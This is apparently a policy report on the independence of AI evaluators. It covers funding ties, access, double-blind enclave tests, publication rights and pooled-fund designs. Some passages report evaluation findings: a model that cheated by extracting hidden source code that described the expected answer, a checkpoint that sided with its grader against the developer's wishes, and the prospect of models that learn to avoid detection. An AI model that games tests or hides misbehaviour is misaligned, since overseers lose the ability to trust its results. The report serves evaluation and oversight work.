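*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes an invented case in which a man evaluates a company that his sister co-founded. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares. He fears that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if his report were critical. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independent evaluation would miss such a pending job offer. A real case would be hard to prove, because people rarely record their reasons for softening a sentence.

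Staff also move between evaluators and funders. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks, now works at METR and was one of the three investigators at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. The fellowships also supply staff to both evaluators and developers, so many people in the field have worked together before.

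METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, which also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

Evaluators have a practical reason to hire former employees of developers. Few people understand how developers train advanced models, and most of them learned it while working for one. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. A ban on former employees would have excluded METR's founder. But prior employment can influence evaluators even when they aren't hoping for a job or doing a friend a favour. People who have worked in the same few places may share assumptions about which risks are serious, and so may all overlook the same risk.

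### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Coefficient Giving is the most important funder to examine. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, set it up with his wife, Cari Tuna. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

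Moskovitz told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A donor trying to protect an investment would be unlikely to say this. Giving the shares away also removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the money available for charity still depends on Anthropic's share price. As long as the nonprofit is unnamed, outsiders can't check whether it funds organisations that evaluate Anthropic.

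The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient's grants.

It also reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists that fund's recommendations among its sources of support. So METR would turn down $100 from an Anthropic engineer but accepts grants recommended by a fund that one of Anthropic's first large investors backs.

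Ties to Anthropic could also make an evaluator too hard on Anthropic's rivals. Coefficient Giving has awarded Redwood Research $36 million (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). One of the three people who investigated OpenAI came from Redwood, whose main funder has links to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Moskovitz also donated to OpenAI in its early days and later fell out with its leaders. In their report, the investigators show no sign of hostility and praise OpenAI's openness several times.

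Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to list their relevant financial interests and relationships, including those with relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The organization's lawyers then recommend a remedy, such as telling the other people approving the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the staff member from the decision. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

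These rules are sensible for a grantmaker choosing between two laboratories, one of which employs a friend. But they apply to staff, and the public summary has no rule about investments held by Coefficient's donors. The disclosures also stay inside the organisation, so a reader of an evaluation can't find out whether the person who approved the evaluator's grant has a relative at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's listing could pay for

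Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each. The table converts the giving that Canelakes describes to that price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $46 billion | As employees give |
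| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Within a year of the listing for most shares, if they choose |

The co-founders' pledge is the least certain. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled on amounts, dates or recipients. Employees can also place their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to a charity.

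Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and some donors will prefer malaria nets or animal welfare. But evaluation is such a small field that even a small fraction would transform it. One-thousandth of the employees' shares and the company's match would be about $66 million. That would pay all 35 of METR's staff for nearly four years, even if each earned its top advertised salary.

METR couldn't accept a gift from those employees. Evaluators like Transluce could, and they could use it to hire people METR also wants. Unless other donors make up the difference, the listing will favour the evaluators most willing to take money from developers' staff.

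It will also make more of the field's income depend on the stock market. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". At the offer price, the first three sources in the table total about $136 billion, and each $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion.

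This gives an evaluator little reason to hide a bad result. If a damning report lowered Anthropic's share price by 2%, the three sources would lose $2.7 billion, but the loss would be spread across all the charities that might have received the money, and the evaluator's own share would be tiny. A general slump is a bigger danger because it could reduce many evaluators' grants at once, just when developers were looking for costs to cut. Evaluators that hold AI shares in their reserves, as Epoch AI does, would also lose some of those reserves.

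Grant income can swing sharply even without a slump. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from tax filings that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may exaggerate the loss of funding, since American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as income in its first year. Redwood kept working by spending its savings.

More donors would reduce the dependence on Coefficient Giving. Berger said at a public discussion in July that it might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". New donors with Anthropic shares would spread funding decisions among more people, but most of the money would still depend on Anthropic's success.

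### Do evaluators serve the developers?

Some critics think evaluators have become part of developers' publicity. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results suit developers as well as journalists, because a warning that a model can hack or scheme also advertises how capable it is. Developers decide who gets access and which findings to feature in a system card. They then release the model despite the warnings, and each such release makes worrying results seem a little more normal.

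Leicht also points out that the same funders often support both evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluation. Opponents can then accuse those groups of lobbying to increase their friends' income, even if the policy is good. He suggests separating the organisations that run tests from those that campaign to make them compulsory. He also wants evaluations to produce a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". A developer could still ignore the recommendation, but everyone would know.

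Some campaigners for strict limits on AI argue that evaluators have accepted the wrong burden of proof. Evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous, and if they find none, the developer carries on. These campaigners believe that a developer should have to show that its model is safe before it proceeds, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. They also argue that evaluators who work on developers' terms make the present arrangement look more responsible than it is, and use money and talent that could go into winning stricter laws.

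In most places, though, the law lets developers release models without proving them safe, and evaluators didn't choose that rule. If a government reversed it, someone would still have to check the developers' proof, which would take much the same skills and tests as evaluation does now. Legislators may also be more willing to require outside assessment once organisations exist that can do it. Illinois has already passed a law that depends on such organisations. None of this answers Leicht's complaint about releases that go ahead regardless, which only developers or the law can fix.

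METR's main answer to its critics is that cooperation lets it see what would otherwise stay hidden. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* notes that the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) tells donors that this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The exercise also covered models the companies were using internally, which a test at public release could miss.

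The argument is sound, although METR is assessing its own work in a document written for its funders. An outsider with an ordinary account can't test an unreleased model, and no one outside OpenAI could have read the 1,300 transcripts from the July incident without its help. OpenAI's cooperation came with an agreement that METR would not examine the training, and METR would probably have got no access if it had insisted on doing so. METR disclosed what it had agreed to leave out, so readers can rely on its answers to the seven questions without assuming that anyone independent has examined the rest.

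## Rules that protect an evaluator's independence, and how to check them

Evaluators have begun to publish rules about whose money they accept, which staff may work on a test, and what a developer may remove from the report. Each rule covers one source of pressure, so an evaluator can follow it strictly and still give in to pressure from another. Readers can check some of these rules against public records, but others appear only in private contracts.

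### Rules about money

Refusing a developer's money is easiest before an evaluator has used it to hire staff. METR and AVERI both refuse cash from the leading developers, but they treat those companies' employees differently. The table draws on METR's account of its funding and on MINT Research's summary of AVERI's policy.

| Source of support | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from leading AI companies | Refuses | Refuses |
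| Gifts from their executives | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gifts from their other employees | Refuses | Accepts |
| Free model use | Accepts, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Accepts, from six companies including the same three |

AVERI's rule excludes executives, who have the most power over an evaluator because they can grant or refuse access. Ordinary engineers usually can't, but METR's rule also excludes those whose wealth depends on the company's success. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may, but many small gifts from one company's staff can add up to a large share of a budget. An evaluator that accepts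 such gifts can publish the share of its funding that comes from each company's employees, as Transluce does.

Both rules leave the evaluator dependent on developers for free model use, and neither deals with donors who would profit from more auditing. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that an AI insurance company donated to AVERI. Insurers have a commercial interest in audits because they need to know how risky a system is. AVERI also promotes auditing itself. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes its goal as making outside audits of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". That goal gives AVERI a reason to present its own pilot audits as successes, though this is a milder conflict than taking a fee from a developer.

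A ban on pay that depends on results stops a developer from offering a bonus for a reassuring report, but ordinary payment terms can undermine it. If 40% of a $300,000 fee is due when the developer "accepts" the report, the developer can withhold $120,000 while it argues about the wording. The contract should make the last payment due on delivery, whatever the developer thinks of the findings.

### Rules about staff

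Tech Policy Press lists shareholdings among the risks to an evaluator's independence, along with bonuses and reliance on a single client. Rules on shares matter most for evaluators who used to work at a developer. If a critical report lowered a company's share price by 2%, an evaluator who left the company with $2 million in its shares would lose $40,000, while one with a $200,000 pension fund that holds 5% of its money in the company would lose $200. A sensible rule would therefore ban direct holdings and allow broad funds. It should also cover shares in competitors, because an evaluator who owns them may gain from a damaging report.

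Rules for staff don't cover what the organisation itself owns. Epoch AI defends its investments in AI and chip companies by arguing that they will pay off when its work matters most, since rapid growth in AI would give it both more to study and more money to study it with. The argument makes sense for a research institute, but the investments also give Epoch a small stake in the success of companies it tests.

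Recusal means removing a person with a conflict of interest from the work. It suits a large organisation better than a small one, which may have only one specialist in, say, engineered viruses. Losing that person could damage the test more than the conflict would. In that case, the specialist could advise on the questions while someone else grades the answers and writes the conclusions. The report could then explain the arrangement.

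It is harder to recuse the head of an institute, who affects its priorities even without working on a particular test. Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI for seven years. An institute in this position can decide in advance who will supervise any work on its leader's former employer.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in the assessment any that remain. This is useful because no list of banned payments will cover every friendship or former job. But METR's rules on confidential information also cover funding and relationships with developers. If confidentiality prevents METR from describing a conflict, it should at least tell readers that one exists.

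### A shared standard

Separate policies are hard to compare, so evaluators have also tried to agree on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the forum's launch in San Diego, where the forum planned to release a new standard. Speakers included staff from Transluce, AVERI, METR, SecureBio and RAND.

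An evaluator that claims to follow AEF-1 should state in each report which of the standard's conditions the work met. Readers could then compare reports without having to find and interpret the contracts. Sending a speaker to the launch doesn't commit an organisation to the standard, and even a formal commitment wouldn't show whether a particular evaluation met it, because the same evaluator may get generous access from one developer and very little from another.

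### Access that matches the claim

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it wants to find out. An evaluator may need only a customer's account to learn whether a chatbot gives customers harmful advice. To learn whether a model hides its bad behaviour, the evaluator probably needs to read the model's reasoning and may need records of its training.

OpenAI gave METR fairly deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), this included the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool, and answers to questions about risk. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

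METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if it and OpenAI could both catch such open misbehaviour, they would probably notice something worse. But a future model that misbehaved less might be safer or might have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that evaluators can't distinguish between these with a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

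Apollo Research has proposed a way to get some of that access. In an essay that MINT Research summarises, it argues that bad tendencies may appear partway through training and become hard to see by the end. It describes three levels of access:

- Evaluators test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
- They also examine the training data and the tasks on which the developer trained the model.
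- They review what the developer did each time it noticed a warning sign.

Apollo has already tried the first level on an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. After further training on artificial documents, a late checkpoint sided with the automated grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time in one scenario, and an earlier checkpoint did so 40% of the time. This shows that checkpoints can behave very differently, but not that testing the final model would have missed the problem. Apollo also wants to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in convincing developers that they need them.

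Developers worry that this sort of access would reveal valuable secrets. To reduce that risk, Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run or letting the developer run the evaluator's test. If the developer runs the test, though, the evaluator must trust it to use the right checkpoint and return all the answers.

A rule that requires "adequate access" leaves room for disagreement about what is adequate. Evaluators can make the dispute public by listing what they requested, what they received and which questions they couldn't answer as a result.

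### Hiding the questions from the developer

A developer can also learn too much about an evaluator's work, because running a test on the developer's servers exposes every question. Even if a contract forbids storing the questions, the developer may store them by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or their results. The questions also show the developer which risks the evaluator is investigating, and the developer could fix those exact examples without fixing the wider problem.

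An evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no case of a developer handing over a leading model's weights to protect an outsider's benchmark.

In August 2026, Google and AVERI announced a test designed to protect both sides. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by MLCommons. No model had ever processed the questions, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test of the same model with its own private questions.

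The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that others can check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key. Someone who inspected the memory from outside would see only scrambled data.
3. The enclave signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects before sending anything.
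4. The developer sends in the weights, and the evaluator sends in the questions. The program runs only after both sides have approved the code.
5. The evaluator receives the results, and the enclave shuts down.

Each side may also have secret code, which the other would normally want to read before approving it. The design therefore lets each side black out parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave, so AVERI could approve code that it couldn't fully read.

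### What AVERI could not verify

The pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Google's model relied on proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this limitation, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's exact operating system from its source code, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

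These gaps all left AVERI relying on Google, the company it was hiding the questions from. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to subvert its own service or hide a leak in its code to see the prompts. Neither seems likely in a test of a small model that had been on sale for a year. A government testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons would want stronger proof.

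Trask and colleagues also do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. An evaluator could test this by sending the same harmless questions to both versions and comparing the answers.

Many of the people who reported the test had an interest in its success. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an employer or affiliation. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software for exchanging and approving code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* thanks Google for early funding and Coefficient Giving for several years of support. A team without these ties should inspect the system before others rely on it, although the ties don't make the description of the method wrong, and the authors disclosed its main weaknesses.

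The pilot was still an advance on a 2024 trial, in which OpenMined tested the idea with Anthropic and AISI. That trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had secrets to protect. The 2026 test protected a commercial model and unpublished questions, but the model fitted on a single processor. Trask and colleagues have yet to try the method on many processors working together, which the largest models need.

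They put the extra computing cost below 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much it would cost to replace the questions after an ordinary test. Suppose two people each spent six weeks on agreements and code review at $5,000 a week, adding $60,000 to the cost of a double-blind test. If the test used 200 questions that cost $100 each to write, replacing them would cost $20,000, so it would be cheaper to write new ones. But 200 expert questions at $1,890 each, the price in the earlier invented example, would cost $378,000 to replace, so the double-blind test would be cheaper.

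AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. The public learned how to run such a test. Nobody published a safety score for the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the public doesn't know whether it passed.

### The right to publish

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would look for confidential information and not change METR's conclusions. METR says the review didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

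An informal understanding about publication can work well until an evaluator finds something that would seriously harm the developer, and by then the people who agreed to it may have left. A contract can give the evaluator a right to publish and list the permitted reasons for cutting material from the report, such as trade secrets or dangerous instructions. It can also set a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which the evaluator may publish if the developer hasn't replied.

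Some cuts to a report are reasonable but still change what a reader would conclude, so the evaluator should keep the right to say that a cut removed important evidence, even if it can't describe that evidence. For serious disputes, the two sides could name an outside expert in advance to read the full version and decide whether the cut fits the agreed reasons.

None of these terms requires an evaluator to publish anything or prevents it from softening its own report to protect a relationship. METR acknowledged that concern for its relationship with OpenAI influenced its investigation of the company. An evaluator could announce each test when it begins, along with what it plans to publish, so that readers can tell when results are missing. Medical researchers register trials partly for this reason. If a developer objects that an announcement would reveal an unreleased product, the evaluator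 could leave out the model's name until the model is released.

### What reports tell their readers

Published evaluations often leave out the information needed to judge their independence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. It proposed that evaluators publish a standard summary covering who did the work, its scope and methods, their access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

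*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to explain a test's purpose and method, the model and settings used, and the limits of the results. An evaluator could do all of this thoroughly without mentioning who paid for the test.

Disclosure rules also need a threshold, so that evaluators don't have to report every minor payment. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more and says it may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. A $25,000 contract is trivial for an organisation as well funded as Epoch, but it would be a quarter of the income of an evaluator that takes in $100,000 a year. A better rule would have evaluators disclose any payment above $30,000 or 5% of their annual income, whichever is lower.

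Each report should also state what support the evaluator received from the developer, even if the evaluator discloses it elsewhere. METR's note on independence at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report covers secrecy and OpenAI's review, but not free model use, which METR discloses on a general page about the organisation. A journalist who copies a figure from the report may never open that page.

### Eight questions for three evaluations

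The table applies eight questions to AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch's 2026 evaluation of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath.

| Question | AVERI | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the evaluator? | Nobody paid AVERI for the work | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens | Google DeepMind was the client; the fee is not public |
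| Could payment depend on the result? | No fee | No fee | Contract terms are not public |
| What other ties exist? | Some donors work for AI companies | Some staff have friends at AI companies | Epoch owns AI shares |
| Did the access suit the claim? | Yes, for trying out the method | Good for abilities, weaker for hidden motives | Access terms are not public |
| Could the developer see the questions? | The enclave hid them, with some gaps | Yes, when METR sent them to the model | Google had no advance access to the private problems |
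| Who could stop publication? | Terms are not public | OpenAI, for some conclusions | Epoch seeks full editorial control |
| What result did the public get? | No score | Three very different estimates | 48% on Tier 4 |
| Who could repeat the test? | Someone with the private questions and the model | Someone with METR's tasks and similar access | Someone with the private problems and the tool |

AVERI does well on payment and on hiding its questions, but a customer choosing a model learns nothing from the result, so adding up the good answers would be misleading. The technical report is valuable to someone designing a secure test, even without a score.

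METR's report is the most open about its own weaknesses. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a human would take. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement.

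METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared. Even a reader who trusts METR completely therefore has to trust OpenAI for some of the evidence. METR's refusal to take developers' money doesn't solve this problem, but publishing the scores it relied on would help.

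Epoch's case is almost the reverse of AVERI's, because Epoch took a developer's money and the public got a clear score. Tier 4 has about 50 problems, so a score of 48% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Google had no advance access to the private problems, which is reassuring, but any earlier test on Google's servers would have sent it the text of the questions. Readers also need to know whether the score came from the original problems or the version Epoch corrected in June.

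Epoch AI could answer most of the remaining questions by adding four details to Google DeepMind's entry in its public client list: a fee range, who ran the test, which version of the problems they used, and whether Google could have stopped publication.

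## Changing who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Even an evaluator that discloses its donors, recuses conflicted staff and wins the right to publish may still need the developer to invite it back. Some researchers therefore want someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. No published study seems to have tested this in AI, but economists have tested it with pollution auditors in India.

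### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

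According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers moved a randomly chosen half of the plants to a new system with four parts:

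1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

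Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants that had stayed on the old system, where auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Readings of particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, show how auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of these readings that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

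| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new system greatly reduced this but did not end it.

Plants on the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average reading was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants on the old system contributed to this gap, and capping the highest readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power, compared with under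 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together because they had too few plants to test each separately. They also expected some parts to fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with re-checks. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and still take bribes.

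The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at plants on the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently faced a re-check also reported more accurately at plants on the old system, perhaps because they thought re-checks might happen there too.

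Some audit firms in the experiment worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. For a subject such as engineered viruses, there may be only two or three suitable teams. They could take turns, but the developer would soon know all of them.

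Re-checks should transfer better to AI evaluation, because a developer can keep a fixed copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas pollution changes from day to day. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests and distorts the results of five. If a second team repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those five.

Repeating a test may still not expose the shading. In the earlier invented example, a firm lowered its count of harmful answers from 12 in 100 to 7 by calling five of them borderline. A second firm that made 100 new attempts could easily get 7 or 12 by chance. The second firm should therefore also grade the original 100 answers, without seeing the first firm's grades.

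Accuracy bonuses are riskier. Two competent teams measuring a factory's pollution should get similar results, because there is a true value to measure. But if an expert red team finds a weakness that the second team misses, the better team would lose a bonus that depends on agreement. Such bonuses suit fixed tests with clear answers, and a flat fee is safer for open-ended work.

The Gujarat pool was money raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy, or whether they would try to influence whoever spent it.

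### Four arrangements and their backers

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Industry pool run at arm's length | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | The fund |
| Developer pays but does not select | The developer | A regulator or other outside body |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The government, which uses its own staff or contractors |
| Accredited private auditors | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list |

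Two researchers at AI policy nonprofits proposed the first arrangement in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, into an assessment fund. The fund would choose and pay assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly because competitors that spend money together can break antitrust law. Anthropic has also said it prefers pooled or government funding.

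The second arrangement has less explicit support. Thurnherr and colleagues see a case for making AI companies bear most of the cost, since they gain most from advanced models, but warn against letting the companies do the testing too. They suggest that a public body act as a broker and negotiate model access for evaluators. It could then also check whether the contracts covered the right risks. A broker could go further and choose the evaluator at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

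Thurnherr and colleagues would choose between government and private developers of evaluations in two steps. They would first identify who has the expertise, money, model access and secret information that the test needs, and then ask which of those candidates would be quick and independent enough. They would have a government institute build a test of detailed instructions for a biological weapon if the test needs classified material and deep access to the model. For a test of how much a model helps people who have only public information, they suggest that the government could fund several outside groups instead. They would also let companies build some tests themselves, provided that a public body could readily tell if a test didn't work.

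Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, accredited at different grades and in different specialities. A separate nonprofit would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, as it does for the American body that oversees company auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, that would gain from such a market.

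Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms, but it doesn't stop a developer from picking the gentlest firm on the list. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates.

Brundage and colleagues list levies, pools run by regulators, fees from business customers and payment by insurers as ways to pay evaluators, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. Insurers want accurate results, but mainly about losses they would have to cover, so an insurer that excludes damage from cyberattacks has little reason to pay for a hacking test.

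### What happened to the AI Safety Fund

The industry already has a small pooled fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023 and has more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that the second had awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was roughly $460,000. SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois received one for cybersecurity tests. Other recipients included FutureHouse, Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

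An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum is the developers' association, so the companies that supplied much of the money now control the organisation that manages it. This doesn't show that they influenced any grant, but the fund lost its main structural protection because one nonprofit closed. The founders of a new pool should therefore name a replacement administrator in advance.

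The change also makes it harder for evaluators to apply their own rules. Apollo's 2025 norms rule out grants from the companies it tests. A grant from an independently run pool is arguably different from a grant from OpenAI, but the difference is smaller when OpenAI's trade association runs the pool.

The fund also differs from the assessment fund proposed in Tech Policy Press. It pays for research and new tests, but it does not assign an evaluator to each new model or require developers to admit one. Developers would therefore still control access even if the fund's administrator were entirely independent.

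### What a small levy would buy

Under a levy of 0.01% of revenue, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would pay $5 million a year. The table compares this with some existing budgets and grants. The figure for AISI's budget is from Brundage and colleagues, converted at $1.30 to the pound.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Levy on one developer | $5 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | More than $5 million in total |
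| AVERI's launch funding | $7.5 million in total |
| Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million in total |
| AISI | £66 million a year, or about $86 million |

One large developer could pay for a grant round like the AI Safety Fund's every year. Matching AISI's budget would cost it only about 0.17% of its revenue.

The number of evaluations a levy could fund depends heavily on who pays for computing. In the earlier example, six specialists working for four weeks cost $120,000, so $5 million would cover the labour for 41 such evaluations, or 34 if a second team repeated a fifth of the work each time. But METR's team used about $400,000 worth of model credits in six days at OpenAI. If the levy had to cover that much for each evaluation as well, it could fund only nine, even without re-checks. A levy should therefore come with a duty to give the assigned evaluator free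 use of the model, so that free use doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

Whoever designs a levy also has to decide what to base it on. A levy on revenue raises almost nothing from a company that is training a powerful model but has few sales. A levy on capital spending would apply to that company if it built its own data centres, but might not if it rented them. A conglomerate such as Google would have to account for its AI business separately, and would have a reason to make that business look small.

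A pool also has to help pay for evaluating smaller developers' models. At 0.01%, a company with revenue of $500 million would contribute $50,000, less than half the labour cost of one evaluation in the example, though its model might be as dangerous as a larger company's. Because a levy rises and falls with the industry's income, the fund would need reserves to keep testing through a slump.

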